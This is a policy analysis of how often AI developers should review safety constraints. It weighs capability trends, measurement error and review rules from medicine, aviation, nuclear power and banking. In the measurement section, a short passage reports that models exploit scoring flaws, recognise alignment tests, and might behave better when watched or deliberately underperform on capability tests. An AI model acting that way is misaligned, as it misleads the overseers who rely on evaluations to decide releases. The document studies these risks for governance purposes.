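All of these cases come from two American companies, which mostly chose what to disclose about themselves. Anthropic reported its late tests in 2024, but if a developer skipped a round of testing and didn't disclose it, there would be no case to study. Cases in which a threshold was crossed and nobody noticed are also missing, so the record probably makes review rules look more reliable than they are.

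Honest accounts can also be wrong. Anthropic's February rating stood for almost six months before the company corrected it. METR had reviewed a different part of the report, so it could not have found the missing filters. OpenAI's case that Astra was safe to release rests largely on tests that the company designed and ran itself.

It is also impossible to compare the same decision under different rules. Anthropic changed its testing interval, thresholds and reporting over the same few years that its models improved and its competitors caught up or fell back. If OpenAI had reviewed Astra on a fixed date, it might have spent longer on the safeguards or discovered the danger later. The next decision tied to a date is due in January 2027, when Anthropic must end or extend the six-week delay it announced in November.

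## How fast capability moves and how well it can be measured

Choosing a review date means forecasting how much AI will change by then, whereas a capability trigger depends on measurement. Researchers have made several estimates of how fast AI is improving, which all show rapid progress but differ on whether it has recently sped up.

### How fast task lengths are growing

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives a model a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert five hours,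 and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on the period measured. METR first estimated in March 2025 that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks and estimated that they had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and about every 89 days since 2024.

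In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That falls within January's interval for the trend since 2023, so the new figure alone doesn't show a further acceleration.

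The growth formula used earlier converts each doubling time into the change between reviews.

| Trend in time horizons | Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 17-fold |
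| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

If the best model today has a horizon of five hours, then at the November rate the best model would have a horizon of about nine hours at a review in three months, 16 hours at six months and 50 hours at a year.

Reviewers who relied on the oldest trend would meet too rarely. Suppose they wanted to meet each time the horizon quadrupled, which takes about 13 months at the 2019–2025 rate but about seven at the November rate. If they set the date 13 months ahead and the horizon grew at the November rate, it would have grown almost 12-fold by the time they met.

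Even specialists have recently set their forecasts too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, according to Faisal, the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to the top of Cotra's range. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

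The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the November rate, a factor of 2.3 is more than four months of progress.

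An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, so the series is a better basis for setting a date, or a relative trigger such as each fourfold rise, than for setting a fixed threshold such as 40 hours. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, an error that would change the growth rate.

Relative triggers have their own problem, because the same multiple can represent different amounts of progress at different levels of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A trigger set at a fourfold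 increase would have fired too readily while models were in the lower range.

### Whether progress has sped up

Another measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for the first time and proposed loss as a shared safety measure.

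Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times with other ways of fitting the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The published record contains only 13 models, so a few recent ones have a large effect on the second line.

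The speed-up may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, reviewers who projected the new rate forward would schedule reviews too close together. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), doubts it but thinks it possible. Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also seems to have steepened in 2026, though less clearly.

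Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, did not change trend in early 2026. METR and the research group Epoch AI had both found an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

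Anthropic's progress may also have sped up. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's scores on a benchmark index have improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

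### What falling prices change

A change in the cost of using AI can alter a risk even if the strongest model stays the same. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes the method, which is to find the cheapest way to reach the same score at successive dates.

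In one much-quoted example, the cost of a given level of performance fell faster than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates that by mid-2026 a newer model could do about as well for 1/725 of the cost. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in those 18 months.

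Suppose reviewers accept weak safeguards against some misuse because the misuse would require $100,000 worth of AI use. At the average rate of decline, the cost would be about $28,000 after six months and $7,700 after a year. None of the five benchmarks measures misuse, so the rate for misuse could be higher or lower. A falling cost would not trigger a review if only new or stronger models could do so, but reviewers who met on a fixed date could check the cost.

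### Why training compute is a weaker trigger

A compute trigger works best when developers improve models mainly by training them with more compute. But developers can now also make large gains after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. When METR ran both on the same tasks with the same software, it estimated a time horizon of five minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3. A trigger tied to pretraining loss would have missed almost all of this improvement.

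The comparison shows that counting pretraining compute alone is no longer enough. It doesn't show how many extra operations o3 needed, because loss is not the same as compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a threshold that counts all training compute, as California's does, should catch part of the change.

OpenAI's longer record shows the same pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Except for one larger model, nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length.

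METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use the reasoning they write out while solving a problem, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. This hypothesis could explain why the trend in OpenAI's loss changed in 2026 while the trend in the capability indexes did not. It also matters for review, because customers may pay for longer reasoning than testers did. A model could then show an ability in use that it had not shown in testing, with no change in its training computation.

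Estimates of a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency suggest that better training methods also weaken a compute trigger. In a personal comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, a METR employee prefers loss to compute as a measure for pacing AI development, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This milestone serves as a condition for relaxing the constraint, which most company policies lack.

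Loss has some advantages over test scores. Lorica notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning has taught the model to write code or solve science problems.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss does not reflect the reinforcement-learning stage at all. By Lorica's account, Anthropic also fears that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Companies use different data and divide text into units differently, so their loss figures are hard to compare. The limits would also be hard to choose. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

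Based on OpenAI's figures, such a trigger could lead to unevenly spaced reviews. If a review were due each time loss dropped by 0.05, reviewers would have waited about 27 months between reviews at the earlier rate, during a period when reasoning models greatly extended what AI could do. At the 2026 rate, they would meet about every four months.

### How far to trust a test score

A trigger can use capability tests directly, but the scores depend on how testers run them. METR first tries each model on a small practice set, where staff choose its tools and fix avoidable failures. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o's estimated time horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, probably because its tools and prompts suited them. Anthropic's 2024 tests also understated its models' capabilities because they left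 out basic techniques. When tests understate what a model can do, the review starts late.

Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January's update, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because METR had changed its tasks. Under a policy with a 180-minute threshold, the same model would have been below the threshold on the old tasks and above it on the new ones. The margins of error on both estimates were too wide to establish whether the model had crossed it.

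Tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model that surprised Cotra had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November growth rate, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. If a threshold had been set within that range, no one could have dated precisely when models crossed it.

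METR added much longer tasks in November, but these take a lot of work to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks four times as long as today's best model can handle will be within reach of newer models in about seven months.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Sometimes a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of completing the task, and METR's staff may not catch every case. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

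Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success is harder to define. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

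This gap matters most for thresholds about replacing researchers, since research involves a lot of judgement. A trigger based on METR's tasks could fire well before a model could do a researcher's whole job. The gap matters less for cyberattacks. Attackers can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, so a benchmark with checkable answers may be a fair guide.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a 2026 model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. METR's researchers had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which look at how a model tends to behave, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

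A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not behave differently. If it behaves better, reviewers could loosen a constraint too soon. If it deliberately does badly on a capability test, its results may never trigger a review. The first problem seems more immediate, because developers already use alignment tests as evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and models can recognise those tests.

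### Assessments that take longer than a model stays new

METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in a day, but staff also have to set up access, repair faults and check suspicious results. METR doesn't measure every model. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. A review rule based on METR's figures could not have been applied to those models when they came out.

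Two weeks is still short compared with the time between models. Claude Opus 4.6 came about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Laboratory trials take much longer, and Anthropic found in biology that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. At the November rate, METR's horizon would grow about tenfold during a year-long trial, though biological skills may improve at a different speed.

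Late results are still useful, mainly when they show danger. If a trial shows that an old model gave people dangerous help, a stronger successor can probably do so too, and reviewers have a reason to keep or tighten the successor's safeguards. A finding that the old model gave no such help is only weak evidence that the successor won't. A developer that waits for trials before loosening a constraint may therefore always have evidence about a weaker model than the one it wants to release. It could reduce the problem by starting trials during development, or by loosening the constraint only for the model that researchers tested.

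The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review of the evidence by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has had similar difficulty keeping up with AI. In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions because AI was changing within months and sometimes weeks. AI developers could split their own reviews in the same way, with a full assessment once a year and brief updates on whatever had changed most.

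### Which errors delay a review

A measurement error can delay a review triggered by a capability threshold without affecting one set by date. If testers consistently report half of a model's true horizon, a review triggered by a fixed threshold will come one doubling late, which is 3.6 months at the November rate. The measured growth rate will still be right, so a date based on it will be unaffected.

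| Error | Effect on a trigger | Effect on a date based on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores consistently too low | A fixed threshold fires late | Little effect |
| Scores consistently too high | A fixed threshold fires early | Little effect |
| Models near the maximum score | May never fire | Too far off, because growth seems to have slowed |
| Counting only pretraining | Fires late or never | Too far off |
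| Relying on an outdated growth rate | No effect | Too far off if growth has sped up |
| Treating a brief surge as the new trend | No effect | Too soon |
| Slow assessment | Fires late | The evidence may not be ready |

The largest uncertainty in setting review dates is which past trend will continue. METR's doubling times range from 89 to 196 days depending on the period, a much wider spread than the 10% that ErnestScribbler found from changing the method. Reviewers can limit the resulting error by setting only the next date at each meeting, using the most recent growth rate. At the November rate, the time horizon grows by about 21% for each month a review is delayed.

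Unlike a fixed date, a capability threshold does not limit how late a review can happen, and reviewers may take a steady measurement as a sign that nothing has changed. Triggering a review too early is a smaller problem, unless reviewers respond to several false alarms by raising the threshold.

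## Rules that combine dates and triggers in other regulated fields

Drug trials involve too few patients to reveal every rare side effect, so medicines regulators keep reviewing drugs after approving them. The European Union reviews them on fixed dates and also when new evidence suggests a problem. Its records show how much each kind of review contributes, which nobody can yet measure for AI.

### Scheduled reports and safety signals

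A company that sells a medicine in the EU must send regulators periodic safety update reports, which reassess the medicine's risks and benefits using all the evidence so far. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) sets out the standard timetable. The company reports every six months until the medicine has been on the market for two years, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that. The agency's current page, *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, gives the same timetable.

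EMA publishes a list of reporting intervals for individual substances, which overrides the standard cycle. It updates the list every month, and changes normally take effect six months later. Reasons for a shorter interval include a newly approved use, signs of misuse, and use by groups that researchers have hardly studied, such as pregnant women. Regulators can also demand a report at any time.

Companies must report urgent safety information through a separate channel, without waiting for the next scheduled report. Regulators also search for safety signals, meaning information that suggests a new link between a medicine and a side effect, or a new aspect of a known link.

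AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine shows why the second route is necessary. The EU authorised it on 29 January 2021, and on 7 March Austria alerted other countries to unusual blood clots in people who had received it. Regulators had updated the vaccine's product information by 24 March, 17 days after the alert, according to EMA's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks* for 2019 to 2022. A standard six-month report would have covered data up to about the end of July, and the company would have had another 70 days to submit it. Regulators had also already tightened the reporting schedule by requiring monthly safety summaries for at least the first six months.

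### Which route leads to more action

EMA counted the results of both routes over those four years.

| | Scheduled reports | Confirmed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 3,373 | 273 |
| Changes to a medicine's authorisation or product information | 620 (18%) | 142 (52%) |
| In-depth safety reviews that followed | 4 | 3 |

Scheduled reports led to more than four times as many changes as confirmed signals did. Each confirmed signal was more likely to lead to a change, partly because regulators had already discarded thousands of weaker signals. EMA's own team examined more than 7,000 potential signals. The table also counts a minor new warning the same as a major restriction. No scheduled report led directly to a medicine being suspended. Ten other in-depth reviews began with neither a scheduled report nor a confirmed signal.

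Scheduled reports also contributed to 38% of regulatory actions on a sample of biological medicines in an earlier study cited by Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2012) in *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management*. In another earlier study, researchers traced the first detection of 64% of selected side effects to scheduled reports. However, a statistical search of side-effect reports would have found about 54% of important problems earlier than routine monitoring did, according to a study described in PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring*.

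The two routes can also work together. In 2019 a scheduled report on Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, described rare but serious side effects, including deaths, without enough detail for a firm conclusion. Regulators did not wait for the next scheduled report. They opened an in-depth review that April and restricted the drug while they investigated. They kept those restrictions during the review and after it, and added more.

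### Longer intervals and a backlog

The EU's timetable is based on the assumption that older medicines need less frequent review. Ebbers and colleagues examined 70 scheduled reports on biological medicines and found that 37% led to a change in the product information. The figure was 15% for medicines more than ten years old, but it was highest, at 54%, for those between five and ten years old, when the standard interval has already lengthened to three years. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that the interval may lengthen too soon.

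Reports covering more than a year led to changes about as often (35%) as those covering six months or less (31%). Two short reports might therefore lead to more changes in a year than one long report. But regulators choose shorter intervals for medicines they worry about, so the extra changes may not be due to the interval.

Very long intervals caused a different problem: many reviews fell due in the same year. When EMA created its list in 2012, it gave 1,880 of the 3,349 entries a 13-year interval ending in 2025. Most were old medicines without pressing safety issues. By February 2022, 1,188 of these reviews were still due in 2025, in addition to a usual workload of about 868 a year, according to Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*.

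A statistical tool scheduled the medicine reviews to spread out the work, based on intervals that national experts had proposed for 45 substances. It gave older medicines longer intervals and shortened the interval if a recent signal had required regulatory action. Simulations showed that at 868 reviews a year, regulators would not have reached some medicines by 2100. Raising the target to 1,000 would let them reach every medicine by 2038, and regulators adopted that plan. AI companies could face a smaller backlog of this kind if they gave many constraints the same review date.

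Lengthening the interval suits medicines because a drug stays the same while experience with it accumulates. A released AI model may stay the same too, but companies replace their models within months. An interval that applied to a company's newest model would keep resetting to its starting length.

### Approval that ends when something changes

Aviation regulators rely more on change as a trigger. DO-330, an aviation standard, covers the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how it treats a tool that engineers want to use again:

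- If the tool and the conditions of its use are the same as before, the approval stands.
- If only the operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, after working out which parts of the earlier approval still hold.

A change to the tool requires a new approval if it affects the tool's role in showing that the aircraft software is safe, so a small change can require one when a large change does not. A fourfold compute trigger, by contrast, depends only on the amount of change. Giving an AI agent access to the internet might alter its risks more than a large rise in effective compute, but it would not set off the trigger.

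A rule that requires review only when something changes can miss problems that develop without a change. Nuclear plant operators in the EU need approval for significant modifications, but a 2014 directive also requires them to reassess a plant's safety at least every ten years, even if they have changed nothing. The reassessment must consider ageing equipment, operating experience, new research and changes in international standards. Ten years would be far too long for AI, but a company could keep a fixed review date alongside a capability threshold to catch problems that the threshold misses.

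Zietsman proposes that documents governing AI systems state which events end their validity, how long they last if none of those events happens, and who must start the next review. Zietsman also suggests listing the assumptions behind each document. For example, the safety case for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions, assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If those assumptions stop being true, the safety case no longer holds, even if no listed event has occurred and the review date is months away.

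None of the 34 documents that Zietsman studied specified a date or event after which it would no longer be valid. Most were working instructions for AI systems, so the result does not describe companies' safety policies, several of which do have review dates. Zietsman also designed the scoring method, which AI models then applied. No data yet link a missing expiry condition to a failure.

In aviation, engineers must stop relying on a tool when it loses its approval. An AI company that copied this rule should set an expiry date for its finding that a model is safe enough for general release, rather than for the constraint.

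### A scheme modelled on bank capital rules

Bank regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar scheme for models that AI companies use internally. Its requirements would tighten during surges in capability and relax in calmer periods. The requirements could include more independent testing, limits on the tools a model can use, and a cap on how quickly a company gives more people access.

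Regulators would detect surges with a Capability Surge Index. Its main input is the recent growth of "effective compute-at-risk" across the most important AI companies. A model's effective compute-at-risk is its effective training compute multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many people and systems it could affect. A model with 3 × 10^26 operations, an autonomy score of 0.70 and a reach score of 0.15 would count as 3.15 × 10^25 operations. If a company disclosed little about a model, regulators would use the higher end of the plausible range for each score.

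The index's two faster inputs are whether models have crossed danger thresholds declared in advance and how quickly scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Crossing a threshold could also tighten controls immediately. Regulators would have to respond publicly to the index but would decide for themselves how much to change the requirements.

Nobody has tested the scheme. Mehta gives no formula for combining the three inputs and no value at which a surge begins, and the thresholds in the worked example are illustrative. The main input also has a weakness, because both scores compare a model with the industry's leading system. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would not change, and the surge would have to show up in the tests of AI agents.

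Relaxing requirements when progress slows is also risky. Slower progress doesn't make existing models less dangerous, and progress can seem to slow because models have reached the maximum score on a test. Mehta argues that rules are more likely to survive politically if they visibly relax in calm periods. That may be true, but a calm period alone wouldn't be evidence that a constraint was no longer needed.

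Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent. Investors constantly reassess the risk of lending to a bank, but nothing similar happens for a model. AI also changes within weeks or months, whereas credit cycles take years. Mehta accepts that the scheme could give false assurance if its measures looked more rigorous than they were.

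### A combined rule over two years

Suppose a company gives only vetted users access to its newest model's most advanced hacking functions. It reviews this constraint on a scheduled date, or earlier if effective compute has quadrupled since the last review. The date is normally six months after the last review. If compute quadruples before then, the company schedules the next review for three months later, and it keeps using three-month intervals until compute grows less than twofold in one of them.

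Suppose also that effective compute grows ninefold in the first year and, as progress doubles in speed, 81-fold in the second. The example's figure of 1,680 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, comes from a hypothetical model described by Mehta.

| Review | Month | Reason | Growth since the last review | Total hours so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Six-month date | 3-fold | 1,680 |
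| 2 | 12 | Six-month date | 3-fold | 3,360 |
| 3 | 15.8 | Trigger | 4-fold | 5,040 |
| 4 | 18.8 | Three-month date | 3-fold | 6,720 |
| 5 | 21.8 | Three-month date | 3-fold | 8,400 |

The company holds five reviews, which take 8,400 hours, or the work of about two and a half full-time testers. Reviewing only at the six-month dates would require four reviews and 6,720 hours, but would allow ninefold growth between reviews in the second year. Reviewing only at the fourfold trigger would also require four reviews, provided the trigger worked.

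The result does not depend much on the starting rate. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. If growth started at that rate and doubled in speed in the second year, there would still be five reviews.

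The rule is more sensitive to what the company measures. If the company counts only training computation and ignores better methods, it will measure threefold growth in the first year and ninefold in the second. The trigger will never fire before the six-month date, so the interval won't shorten. The company will hold four reviews, and in the second year effective compute will grow ninefold from one review to the next. To guard against this, the company could shorten the interval based on a different measure, such as METR's time horizons.

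### Cost and review fatigue

At $200 an hour, 8,400 hours would cost about $1.7 million over two years. That is small for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the level at which California's strictest rules apply. But the company may have many constraints, and reviewing twenty of them separately would take 168,000 hours, or nearly 100 years of one person's work. It would need to use the same tests for several constraints.

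Better reviews would take more hours. Mehta gives less weight to hours from testers who depend on the company or have limited access to the model, so the 1,680 hours count as only 588, well below the illustrative minimum of 1,000 for a high-risk model. Reaching 1,000 with more outside contractors would take about 840 extra hours per review. If every review covered a new model and started from scratch, the two-year total would rise to about 12,600 hours.

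Reviewers may also tire of repeating work that seldom changes anything, and begin to expect to find nothing wrong. Half of the medicine reports that Ebbers and colleagues studied were at least 396 pages long, including appendices. Reports on a subset of the medicines raised 106 new potential safety concerns, but only seven led to a change in the product information at the next report. Some of the others needed more investigation, so the work was not necessarily wasted.

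The combined rule could make this worse in the second year. If each review takes three months, the fifth begins as soon as the fourth ends, and the same team has no time to improve its tests. The company should also set separate conditions for loosening the constraint, such as a minimum wait, so tired reviewers cannot relax it just because a date has arrived.

### When a trigger becomes an excuse

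If no trigger has been met, a company might take this as proof that nothing has changed and skip the scheduled review. The EU's code of practice for AI partly allows this when a model has not changed. Medicines regulators are stricter with new drugs, and a company must submit its scheduled reports even if no safety signal has appeared and even if the drug is not yet on sale.

A company can also use a trigger that does fire to delay a full review. In the two-year example, every review restarts the clock. If the trigger fired in month five, a company could briefly review one test result and move the full review from month six to month eight. To prevent this, a triggered review should restart the clock only if it covers everything the scheduled one would have covered.

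A simpler rule would keep the scheduled dates fixed even when a trigger causes a review between them, much as Anthropic's off-cycle analyses supplement its regular Risk Reports. With scheduled reviews at months 6, 12, 18 and 24 and the same fourfold trigger, the company would hold six reviews instead of five. The extra review would take 1,680 hours, but the company could no longer use a triggered review to postpone a scheduled one.
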